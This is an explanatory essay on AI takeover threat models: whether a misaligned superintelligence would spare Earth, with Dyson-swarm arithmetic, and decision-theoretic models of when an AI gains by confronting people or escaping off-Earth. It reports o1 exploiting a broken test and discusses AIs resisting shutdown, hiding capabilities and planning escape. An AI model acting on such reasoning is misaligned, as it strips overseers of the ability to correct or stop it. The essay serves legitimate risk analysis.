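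Yudkowsky also expects training to produce a jumble of perhaps a hundred different goals, and one insatiable goal would be enough to make the AI want more energy. If each goal had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was would be over 99%. With a 1% chance each, it would still be 63%. These percentages are invented, and the same reasoning implies that the goals might also include some concern for people. By Theorem 3, that concern would protect people only if it outweighed the value of Earth's resources to the other goals.

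In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong (2017) later described an agent that aims for an expected result within a certain range and treats going over as being as bad as falling short. In the two-region example, an agent aiming for an expected score between 1.8 and 2.2 could toss a coin and strip H only on heads, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. Armstrong recognised this problem and also thought the design unstable, because the agent would usually rewrite itself into something else. The project behind *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* has since studied algorithms that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a given target. However, the argument for separation needs an AI whose goals stay limited.

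### How likely is an indifferent AI?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad does not dispute the theorems about indifferent agents. He finds it plausible, but not especially new, that an AI that cared nothing for humanity would treat it badly. As a comparison, he writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He objects that the broader argument for an AI catastrophe is about a wide range of intelligent agents, including ones that care about people.

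Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would therefore seek it, and that they would seek so much of it that humanity permanently lost control of its future. He thinks the theorems fall well short of establishing the third. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

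In the Bit Universe, someone has to decide how much weight the agent gives each region. Thorstad expects human designers to give the human region a high weight, which would lead the agent to bring resources into it from elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could answer that their agent fills a highly weighted region with 1s whether or not the inhabitants want them. Thorstad replies that a real superintelligence might understand human preferences much better than this agent does, and that the theorems give no reason to think otherwise.

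Thorstad also suggests a simple remedy, in which the AI estimates the probability γ that people would judge an action morally non-catastrophic and multiplies the action's value by γ. Suppose γ is 0.01 for stripping H and 1 for leaving it alone. Stripping H is then worth 0.03 points instead of 3, so the agent spares H, which is worth 1 point. The agent would still strip H for a large enough prize, so he also considers using γ² or ruling out every action for which γ is too low.

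Any of these rules might work if engineers could make a superintelligence follow it. But an AI that reliably followed such a rule would already be aligned in the way that matters most here. Most separation scenarios begin with a misaligned AI, so they can't rely on a rule its makers would have had to install.

Failure to align an AI need not be catastrophic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an AI that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned but almost harmless. A catastrophe requires a much worse failure. The AI might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or its other goals might grow until they outweighed even a reasonable concern for people. In Theorem 3, the first would mean a small Δ*u* and the second a large gain elsewhere.

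Thorstad doubts that systems with a sophisticated grasp of language would go wrong to this extent. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise the moral problem, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it were running the laboratories, because an AI can know what people object to without giving their objections any weight.

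### Counting goals

Later theorems were meant to show what most possible agents would do. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of shuffling rewards among the possible states of the world, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most of these agents avoid it.

In reply, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents tend to enter it. Taken literally, this would make withdrawal the normal behaviour of AI. A defender could say that a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same, but then counting states is also a poor guide to shutdown. Dreamland is a problem for arguments that count states or goals, but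 not for Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who assume in their theorems that the agent is indifferent and don't estimate how many agents would be.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that AI would seek power, though in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) he agrees that Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume too much about the agent's surroundings to support a general claim. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including the probabilities it can give them. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer a position that keeps all its existing possibilities and adds new ones.

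Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can predict all of these choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and in one position the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 25% instead of 11%.

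An AI that could leave Earth might face this kind of choice. Staying to fight could give it a better chance of controlling everything, while leaving could protect it from the few outcomes it most wanted to avoid, such as being switched off. An AI that was easy to please might leave, but Tarsney's theorem doesn't show how common such AIs would be.

Tarsney's results are more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would want such power, unless it already expected to do very well without it or trying to get it would mean giving up a great deal. In a world with many strong parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off attractive alternatives, he thinks the general tendency to seek power may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled a single agent that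 nobody could stop, which is close to the case where Tarsney expects the tendency to matter most.

Tarsney also notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has complete power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't defer, one person's power usually limits another's. Humans and a departed AI could each have almost complete control of their own part of the Solar System, but only while neither had a use for the other's part that was worth the effort of taking it.

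## What it would cost an AI to leave Earth alone

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and nearly all the rest passes into empty space. People who expect AI to leave humanity in peace often find this reassuring, because an AI with so much other light available would lose very little by leaving Earth its share.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky accepted that sparing Earth would take only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, but not that an AI would therefore do it. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time. The same fraction of his fortune is $77, and he won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He would have to want to. As in the formal result about indifferent agents, an AI with no wish to keep Earth alive would have no reason to give up light for it, however much light it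 had.

Yudkowsky added that if an AI did care about people, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### Whether people could pay for their sunlight

People might hope to buy the sunlight instead of receiving it as a gift. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage is encouraging here, because it shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

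In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both end up with what they wanted, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

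So trade saves Freedonia one hour. But the law compares trade only with having no dealings at all, and Freedonia has a third option, which is to take Sylvania's land. Suppose the land would save Freedonia five hours and seizing it would take two. Freedonia then gains three hours from conquest and one from trade. A stronger party that cares only about its own gain prefers trade only if

*T* > *L* − *C*

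where *T* is what it gains from trading, *L* is what the weaker party's land is worth to it, and *C* is the cost of taking the land.

A superintelligence would probably change all three for the worse. It could do most human work using fewer resources, so *T* would be small. It could do more with the land, so *L* would be large, and its power would reduce *C*. Yudkowsky compares people to horses. Cars didn't make horses worse at pulling carts, but once a horse's work no longer paid for its hay, its owner might send it to the glue factory. A bargain could raise *C* by making the AI lose more if it seized the land, but comparative advantage alone doesn't protect people from seizure.

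The argument also depends on at least one AI wanting nearly all the light. Yudkowsky thinks training on hard problems will produce one, and he offered OpenAI's 2024 model o1 as an early sign. In a security test, o1 was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test's set-up had kept the program from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a control interface that someone had left open, and restarted the program with a command that printed the answer. This is good evidence that such training makes models persistent, but weaker evidence about how much they would want, because o1 was pursuing an assigned task with a definite end.

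### Taking Mercury apart

To capture most of the Sun's light, an AI would need a Dyson swarm, a very large set of collectors around the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how to build one from Mercury. They were studying whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, and calculated that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough energy to launch them.

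Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw material into space, where other machines turn it into collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the sunlight would arrive as useful power, that a tenth of this power would go into lifting material, and that half the material would be suitable. They allowed five years to turn each load into working collectors.

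On these figures, a square kilometre of collectors supplies enough energy in five years to lift the material for nearly 700 more. The work therefore accelerates. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is removed in the last four years.

Mercury orbits closer to the Sun than Earth does, so the collectors would block Earth's light. Most of their material would leave Mercury between about year 27 and year 31 and then need five years of processing. Sunlight on Earth would stay close to normal for three decades and fail over the next five years or so. People with telescopes could see Mercury shrinking well before they noticed the days getting dimmer.

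How much sunlight the swarm blocked would depend on how the AI arranged the collectors. If they avoid collisions but often shade one another, the swarm stops a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the light, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023). Here τ is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere they occupy. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors have the same total area as the sphere, so τ is 1 and the swarm would stop about 63% of the light. Three times as many collectors would stop about 95%.

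Soares wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that life on Earth will freeze when an AI encloses the Sun. Darkness is more certain than cold, because the collectors around the Sun would radiate the energy they absorb as infrared unless the AI stored it or sent it elsewhere. Earth might then receive about as much energy as it does now, but plants can't use infrared, so people would still starve.

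The 31-year estimate may be too optimistic. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, points out that the beamed power would overheat the planet about two decades into the project. If the Sun's whole output reached Mercury as heat, the surface would settle at about 97,000 K, and even the most heat-resistant materials melt at around 4,000 K. Keeping the launchers solid would add decades or even millennia. But this delay assumes that the AI needs the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed enough iron for a layer half a millimetre thick, but thought a film of about a thousandth of a millimetre, supported by struts, was more likely. An iron film that thin would use about 0.1% of Mercury, plus the struts, so an AI could finish the swarm while most of the planet was still there.

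### The size of the gap

An AI could keep Earth lit by leaving a gap in the swarm. If the Sun were a single point of light, only collectors in the narrow cone between that point and Earth would shade the planet. The gap would then take up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm's sphere, the same fraction of the sky that Earth covers as seen from the Sun. It would have to follow Earth around the Sun. A fixed gap would have to be a band all the way around the sphere, covering about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of it.

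But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and Earth receives light from the Sun's whole face. A collector can therefore block some of that light even when it is well away from the line between the centres of the Sun and Earth. The following correction is an independent calculation that none of the writers discussed here has published.

Light travelling from the Sun's disc to Earth's disc fills a tube that narrows towards Earth. At the swarm, the radius of this tube is

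ρ = *R*ₛ(1 − *r*/*d*) + *R*ₑ(*r*/*d*)

where *R*ₛ is the Sun's radius (696,000 km), *R*ₑ is Earth's radius (6,370 km), *r* is the radius of the swarm at Mercury's distance (57.9 million km) and *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun (149.6 million km). This makes ρ about 429,000 km. A moving gap of that radius covers (ρ/2*r*)² of the sphere, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. A fixed band covers about ρ/*r*, or 0.74%.

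| Gap in the swarm | Share of the sphere | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Moving gap, Sun as a point | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Fixed band, Sun as a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.2 million |
| Moving gap, real Sun | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Fixed band, real Sun | 0.74% | $1.3 billion |

The real Sun makes the moving gap about 30,000 times larger. But nearly all the light that came through would miss Earth, and a second set of collectors, in a wide ring around Earth, could catch most of the light that missed. The ring would need about 0.04% of the main swarm's area. With the ring, the AI would lose little more light than Earth receives, though it would have to build and steer the extra collectors.

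Keeping a fixed band clear of collectors would be difficult as well as wasteful. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so ordinary satellites can't stay out of the band. Only foils light enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold them up could. Each collector could more easily turn edge-on while it passed between Earth and the Sun. A collector at Mercury's distance, orbiting in the same plane as Earth, would have to do this for six or seven hours every 116 days.

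The AI could also build farther from the Sun. Peters (2025) concluded in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar cells only if the sphere was larger than Earth's orbit. He described a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would use 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon and warm Earth by less than 3 K. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity, close to a trillion times as much power as humanity uses. But a complete sphere at that distance has 30 times the area of one at Mercury's distance, so an AI short of material would do better to build close to the Sun and leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

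Earth also has rock and metal, which make up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. An AI that planned to stay in the Solar System and use all the solid material it could get would give up a lot by sparing Earth, even if the loss of sunlight were negligible.

### What a year's delay costs

An AI that planned to settle other galaxies could easily spare the light and rock, which would matter less to it than time. Leaving out the whole 0.74% band would lengthen Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch by less than three minutes.

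Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on *But why would the AI kill us?* that he thought pollution and heat from very fast industrial growth were a more likely danger to people than a Dyson swarm. To keep Earth livable, an AI would have to grow more carefully at first, which he guessed would delay it by closer to a month than a year.

Delay has a permanent cost because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies, the farthest of them now about 13 billion light-years away. Probes that left a year later would reach roughly one light-year less far. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost is about

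3 × 1/(1.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

Each year of delay would put about one galaxy out of the AI's reach. A month's delay would lose it a twelfth of that, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could ever reach.

Christiano guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. People spend far more on preserving the environment, respecting gods they doubt exist and treating fictional characters well. He argued that if an AI cared even that much about the civilisation that built it, this would easily outweigh what it could gain by taking Earth. He therefore thought the debate should be about whether an AI would care slightly about humanity, in either direction, and complained that Soares had hardly discussed this.

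Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that didn't care at all. Christiano accepted that such an AI might kill everyone for resources, but thought complete indifference was a less likely cause of death than several others.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt developed the argument furthest in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, so his figures don't cover an AI that leaves without fighting. He agrees with Soares that if these AIs had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control.

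Greenblatt sees two main sources for the small amount of concern this requires. The AI might have picked it up in training, or someone else might reward the AI for sparing humans. For example, the AI might later meet aliens willing to trade for living humans. It might suspect it is in a simulation whose operators reward kindness. Or it might practise "acausal trade", in which parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want because each can predict how the other reasons. These possibilities are hard to assess. All of them require somebody who cares about people and has resources to spare, and an AI that takes such reasoning seriously.

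He gives an 85% chance that the AI will have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that something will stop a slight motive from being enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. He then adjusts for the chance, perhaps 30%, that the AI cares much more than slightly, and for the possibility that it doesn't want to grow quickly. This leaves a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

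Greenblatt adds a 4% chance of extinction from an AI that actively wants to kill people, or to change them so much that they might as well be dead, and about 5% for extinction from the takeover itself. In total, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so across all cases he expects roughly half of people to die.

These numbers are guesses, and he calls the notes "pretty low-effort". His earlier comments under Soares's post show how easily his estimates change. He first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later lowered it to about 20%.

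### When a delay becomes expensive

Greenblatt's estimate of less than a billionth depends on the AI being patient and having no serious rivals. An AI that valued the near future more than the distant future would lose much more from a delay. If it valued anything it got a year later 10% less, a month's delay would deprive it of almost 1% of everything it wanted, hundreds of millions of times as much as a patient AI would lose. Slight concern for people wouldn't be enough to make it accept that loss. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI also has less to gain from a long struggle for power and more reason to accept a deal with people.

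Rivalry has a similar effect. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every year and one of them pauses for a month to protect Earth. It is then about 6% smaller than its rival. If they double every month, the same pause leaves it half its rival's size, and it may lose a war. They would lose almost nothing if both paused, but unless they can agree to do so, the one that cares about people may have to go ahead without protecting Earth. In his comment, Christiano names conflict between AIs as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

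The takeover itself could also kill people, before the AI chose whether to spare them. An AI with an overwhelming advantage could probably disarm people with little extra effort. A weaker one might kill most people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning, or might make threats and carry them out. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there were, the more likely it would be that one of them could gain from a pandemic. Greenblatt thinks an AI's slight concern for humans does little to prevent these deaths, because killing people at this stage might greatly improve its chance of getting everything else it wants.

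His last exception is that the AI might never get round to it. People and organisations often neglect things they care about slightly and could do easily. A superintelligence running a vast industry might be better at looking after its minor interests, and Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely.

These exceptions matter a great deal for a peaceful separation, though most are less of a problem for an AI that has no rivals and leaves before any takeover. Such an AI would still need the patience to start its industry somewhere other than Earth.

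### What slight concern would buy

Greenblatt's critics mostly accept that an AI would give up little by sparing people. They doubt that it would have the right kind of concern, or that the little concern it had would lead it to keep people alive on Earth.

One reader of the Redwood Research notes accepted the overall argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader thought that if training had gone well enough to produce real concern for people, there would probably have been no takeover. Replacing the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with this figure lowers the chance that slight concern saves people from industrial growth to about 10%, down from about 70%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from a single guess about what AIs will care about.

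In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also expected a weak interest in something like humans to have strange results. Just as people who love nature might redesign it to stop animals from suffering, an AI that was slightly fond of people might replace them with something it preferred, perhaps a facsimile of humanity. Christiano replied that preferences form in messy ways and that an AI could come to care a bit about its makers in many ways. He could see the chance of this being as low as 50%, but not 10%.

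It also matters what "slight" means. Some people give a fixed share of their income to charity, so they give more as they get richer. An AI that did this with a billionth of its resources would spare Earth. But an AI could instead put a fixed value on people and compare it with the value of whatever else it could get. The reader who gave 10–15% imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. To this AI, eight billion people are worth eight million stars. A year's delay would lose it about one galaxy, or something like 100 billion stars, so it would wait less than an hour to save everyone, though the reader thought it would spare them.

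Christiano's examples of human spending are mostly of the first kind, and Greenblatt's argument also holds only for an AI of that kind. Nobody knows which kind training would produce. An AI that maximised the total value of everything in the universe would be of the second kind, and the absolute amount of value it lost to a delay would matter more to it than the fraction lost.

Even an AI with a charitable budget has to choose what to spend it on. Yudkowsky observed that if Arnault spent his fortune on random things, $77 at a time, he would make fewer than three billion purchases, far fewer than the number of possible purchases. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who paid to raise the engines of the Apollo 11 rocket from the ocean floor. Billionaires do spend money on unusual projects, but other people don't get to choose which ones.

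Humanity has a better claim than a random project. It built the AI, it features throughout the AI's training data, and it would already exist when the AI made its decision. The forum post compares this to people discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few would want to create one, but most would be unwilling to let an existing one die out if saving it was safe and cost almost nothing. This is a reasonable basis for hope if AIs absorb that attitude from human writing. But people have also driven many species to extinction through inattention, so an AI would learn a different lesson from human behaviour than from human writing.

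### A shelter instead of a planet

An AI that wanted to keep people alive with as few resources as possible might not preserve Earth. Greenblatt says it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. It could also keep them only as uploads, which he thinks might take closer to a trillionth of its resources. Preserving Earth would take the most resources of the three, though he still expects it to take less than a billionth.

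A shelter could use very little energy. If growing food under lamps took 100 times as much energy as people get from eating it, feeding everyone would take about 8 × 10¹³ W, roughly a two-thousandth of the sunlight Earth receives. The AI would have the rest of the sunlight and the planet's rock and metal. An AI that valued human lives but not the places where people live would have a clear reason to move people into a shelter.

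People living in an AI's shelter would have survived, but the AI would not have peacefully parted from them. Greenblatt's estimates imply a 75% chance that humanity avoids extinction after a takeover. The chance that people also keep a living planet must be lower, but he doesn't give a figure for it.

Another critic of Greenblatt's estimates doubts that many people would survive a takeover. The critic gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance of anything in between. Given a takeover, the critic expects about 89% of people to die. People would resist if the AI began boiling the oceans, which would either stop it early or give it a reason to kill the rest. Hospitals, power grids and armies can limit deaths for a while, but once they collapse, deaths can rise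 very quickly. The critic also expects a rogue AI to behave more like today's models when they malfunction than like a careful planner weighing one galaxy against another.

The point about resistance is good, because Greenblatt's slightly concerned AI has to remain concerned about people who are trying to destroy it. But the 89% seems to depend partly on how the critic sorts the cases. If the 29% and the 8% are the takeovers, and about half of people die in the second group, the average is almost exactly 89%. All the outcomes in which hardly anyone dies then count as cases without a takeover. This excludes the possibility that an AI takes power and harms few people, which is one of the possibilities in dispute.

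Yudkowsky and Soares give a much lower chance of survival than Greenblatt does, though they don't claim to be certain. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare their title to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison. In their analogy, a doctor might save the friend's life but leave him paralysed, and that possibility would be no reason to drink the poison.

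### Spared but not free

An AI that kept Earth habitable might still restrict what people could do. Soares thought an AI worried about a rival superintelligence would find it easier to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to stop them building one. Another commenter disagreed, estimating that several superintelligent guards for every person on Earth would use little energy compared with what people's own bodies need. Guarding people this way would let the AI spare them, but it would also mean watching everyone all the time, and at some point that would be AI rule rather than separation.

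People would also lose nearly everything beyond Earth, and one planet is an extremely small share of the billions of galaxies within reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humanity's remaining territory would be very well run, since a superintelligence that kept people at all could do it properly with few extra resources. But the amount of matter people had would limit how much they could compute, how far their minds could grow and how long their civilisation could last after the stars burned out.

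The gap in the swarm would also give the AI permanent power over people. Its collectors would have to turn edge-on whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun, for as long as anyone on Earth wanted daylight. If the AI left them facing the Sun for a few weeks in summer, it could ruin a harvest.

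## Leaving as an alternative to fighting: the off-Earth exit option

An early AI would be more vulnerable to people than one that could build a Dyson swarm, because people own the computers it runs on and can switch them off. It could try to overpower people, but Potapov, of the SingularityNET Foundation, argues that it might do better to leave. Under what he calls an exit option, the AI would cooperate with people until it could escape their control by becoming self-sufficient away from Earth.

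In his view, most work on AI takeover treats Earth as the only place worth controlling, so an AI that wants power and safety seems bound to fight for the planet. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, had calculated when an AI would gain by fighting, and Potapov asks how an exit would change the answer. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities.)

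### When fighting pays

Saklakov divides time into steps and describes the AI's situation with four numbers:

- *r* is the reward the AI gets in each step it keeps running, where "reward" means whatever its decisions maximise.
- *p* is the chance in each step that people shut it down for good, as long as they still control it.
- *γ*, the discount factor, is how much a reward one step away counts compared with the same reward now. At 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as one today.
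- *C* is the one-off cost of confrontation, which means seizing control so that nobody can ever shut the AI down again.

An AI that complies collects its reward until people shut it down, which is worth

*V*(comply) = *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

An AI that confronts people pays *C* and then collects its reward forever, which is worth

*V*(confront) = *γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*

The incentive to confront, Δ, is the second value minus the first. Fighting makes the AI better off if Δ is positive and worse off if Δ is negative.

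Take an AI with *r* = 1, *γ* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01. Complying is worth about 50.3 and confronting is worth 99 − *C* (not 100 − *C*, because Saklakov gives the AI no reward in the step it spends fighting). So the AI fights if *C* is below about 48.7. This threshold is high. If a war did nothing but pause the AI's work, the AI would accept a pause of up to 67 steps to eliminate a 1% per-step risk.

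Less patient AIs are less dangerous. With *γ* = 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown in each step, the threshold falls to about 3.7. With *γ* = 0.5, the AI wouldn't fight even if *C* were zero and it had a 50% chance of being shut down by the next step. In Saklakov's model, an aligned AI wouldn't fight either, because its aversion to harming people makes *C* very large.

He also assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI loses the same amount by fighting whenever it does so, which means it does best to fight immediately or never. The assumption of certain success matters a lot. If a failed attempt left the AI in the example with nothing, it would need a better than 51% chance of success to make fighting worthwhile, even if it lost nothing else by fighting.

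Saklakov then lets people respond by either trusting the AI and leaving it running or shutting it down before it acts. If Δ is zero or more and both sides know it, people expect a betrayal and shut the AI down first, and the AI, expecting that, has no reason to hold back. If Δ is negative, peace can last, since the AI would be worse off fighting and people would lose a useful machine by shutting it down.

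Saklakov's argument keeps Δ fixed, though he notes that an AI expecting an attack would have more reason to strike. But if people trusted the AI and never shut it down, *p* would be zero and the formulas would give Δ = −*r* − *C*. That is negative whatever fighting costs, so complete trust would remove the AI's motive to fight. His conclusion still holds, mainly because an AI would have little reason to believe a promise never to use an off switch from people who still have the switch. An AI that had moved its computers out of reach would get *p* = 0 without relying on a promise.

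### A factory on Mars

In Potapov's scenario, the AI leaves Earth in stages. An AI that could run robots and supply chains as well as human experts would use local rock and ice for the bulky parts of its factories and import less and less of the rest from Earth. For most of this process, it would still need Earth's factories, power, equipment and laboratories.

He uses Mars to show that the materials exist. It has carbon and oxygen in its air, hydrogen and more oxygen in its ice, ordinary metals in its rock, and plausibly rare-earth elements and nuclear fuel. He doesn't claim Mars is the best site, and his case doesn't depend on it. The difficult part is the engineering, especially making precision components without help. He calls this a massive project with present technology, but says better robots and planning could make it "nearly realizable" over several decades to a century.

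The option to leave Earth changes each of Saklakov's numbers. The risk of shutdown, *p*, falls as the AI copies its computers and power supply to places people can't reach. The cost of fighting, *C*, is high at first because a war would cut off parts the AI can't yet make. The reward, *r*, is higher for an AI that cooperates than for one in hiding with second-rate components. In Saklakov's examples, a patient AI is the most dangerous kind, but Potapov thinks patience could make an AI cooperate, since a patient AI has the most to lose from a war that ruins its chance of becoming independent.

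Potapov concludes that an exit would make Δ negative in more situations, or turn it negative over time. His argument is informal, with no equations or figures of his own. He says someone could formalise it by adding a variable for how much the AI still depends on Earth.

### How soon the AI can leave

A very simple version has a fixed date of departure. Suppose *p* stays at 1% for *n* steps, and then the AI leaves and *p* drops to zero. Neither writer works through this case, but with the same *r* and *γ* as before, complying is worth about

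50.3 + 49.7 × 0.9801ⁿ

The 49.7 is what permanent safety would add if the AI had it today. The 0.9801 is 0.99 × 0.99, because each step of waiting makes safety count for 1% less and adds a 1% risk of never reaching it.

| Steps until the AI can leave | Chance that people shut it down first | Value of complying | Fighting pays if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Certain eventually | 50.3 | 48.7 |
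| 20 | 18% | 83.5 | 15.5 |
| 50 | 39% | 68.5 | 30.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 56.9 | 42.1 |
| 240 | 91% | 50.7 | 48.3 |

With an exit 20 steps away, the AI would accept a stoppage of at most 16 steps, down from 67. If a failed takeover left it with nothing, it would need a better than 84% chance of success to attempt one.

A longer wait removes most of this advantage. If a war would stop the AI's work for 30 steps, *C* is about 26. The AI then waits if an exit is 20 steps away, but fights if the exit is 50 steps away or there is none.

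Saklakov doesn't specify how long a step is. If it is a year, Potapov's several decades to a century correspond roughly to the rows for 50 and 100 steps, where the exit helps but isn't decisive. If it is a month, even a 20-year programme takes 240 steps, and the exit has almost no effect, because people will probably have shut the AI down long before it can leave.

An exit also makes little difference to an impatient AI. With *γ* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1, the chance to leave after 20 steps lowers the threshold only from 3.74 to 3.67. Building a factory on Mars uses resources, and if it took a fifth of the patient AI's reward for 20 steps, the threshold would go back up from 15.5 to 18.8.

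Potapov's other changes have the opposite effect. An AI that depended on Earth for its chips might lose far more than 30 steps of work in a war, and it would then wait even for a distant exit. So the argument is strongest for an AI that is patient, badly needs Earth's industry, and is close to being able to leave. The last two conditions conflict, because an AI that is close to independence has little need for Earth's industry.

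### Preparing to leave and preparing to fight

A high *C* in the early years explains why the AI doesn't attack yet, but not whether it is waiting to leave or waiting until it can win.

If the patient AI cooperates for 20 steps and uses that time to become strong enough to seize control without penalty, its plan is worth 82.9, compared with 83.5 for leaving at the same time. The difference is less than 1% and exists only because the takeover takes up one step. Saklakov acknowledged that his analysis would become more complex if waiting made confrontation easier, as it might in Potapov's staged exit.

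The plans to leave and to fight would also look much the same from outside for 20 steps. In both, the AI would want a stockpile of chips, robots that can repair one another, rockets, and computers with their own power supply in places that are hard to reach. All of these make an AI harder to shut down, and a rocket that can carry a mining machine to Mars can also carry weapons to a city on Earth.

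People could try to find out which plan the AI had, but Saklakov doubts they could determine this exactly. To know whether Δ is negative, they would have to work out what the AI expects from each course of action, which may take too much computing to be practical for a complex system. Supervision also gets harder as the project advances. Potapov points out that long missions with little contact require machines that make their own decisions, so people would have less control over how the AI learned and what it was rewarded for.

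The AI might also hide its progress. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI that people would stop if they knew how capable it was. In the model, if hiding abilities is easy enough and highly capable AIs are fairly rare, every highly capable AI hides its abilities, including well-intentioned ones that value continuing their work. Concealment then doesn't prove hostile intentions, though people who discovered a hidden factory on Mars might still assume them.

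### Stopping the launch

The simple calculation assumes that people behave as usual while the AI prepares to escape. If they became alarmed, *p* would rise. In the case with an exit after 20 steps, a rise from 1% to 4% during those steps would reduce the plan's value to 49. The AI would then do better to abandon the plan and accept the original 1%. A single 50% chance that people stopped the AI as it left would have almost the same effect.

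People would have a reason to shut down a departing AI just before its launch. In Saklakov's game, they hesitate to shut down a peaceful AI because they would lose the benefits it provides. But an AI that is about to leave may take most of those benefits with it, so people could get nearly everything they wanted by letting it work until the day before the launch and then switching it off. An AI that expected this would have a reason to leave early, prepare in secret or attack.

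Mohseni reaches a similar result with a two-stage model. In the first stage, people can halt the AI's progress towards independence. They do so whenever they expect to be worse off in the second stage than they are now, even if some later arrangement would be better for both sides than halting. The AI could prevent this by committing itself to such an arrangement, but the commitment would have to remain binding after the AI had become stronger.

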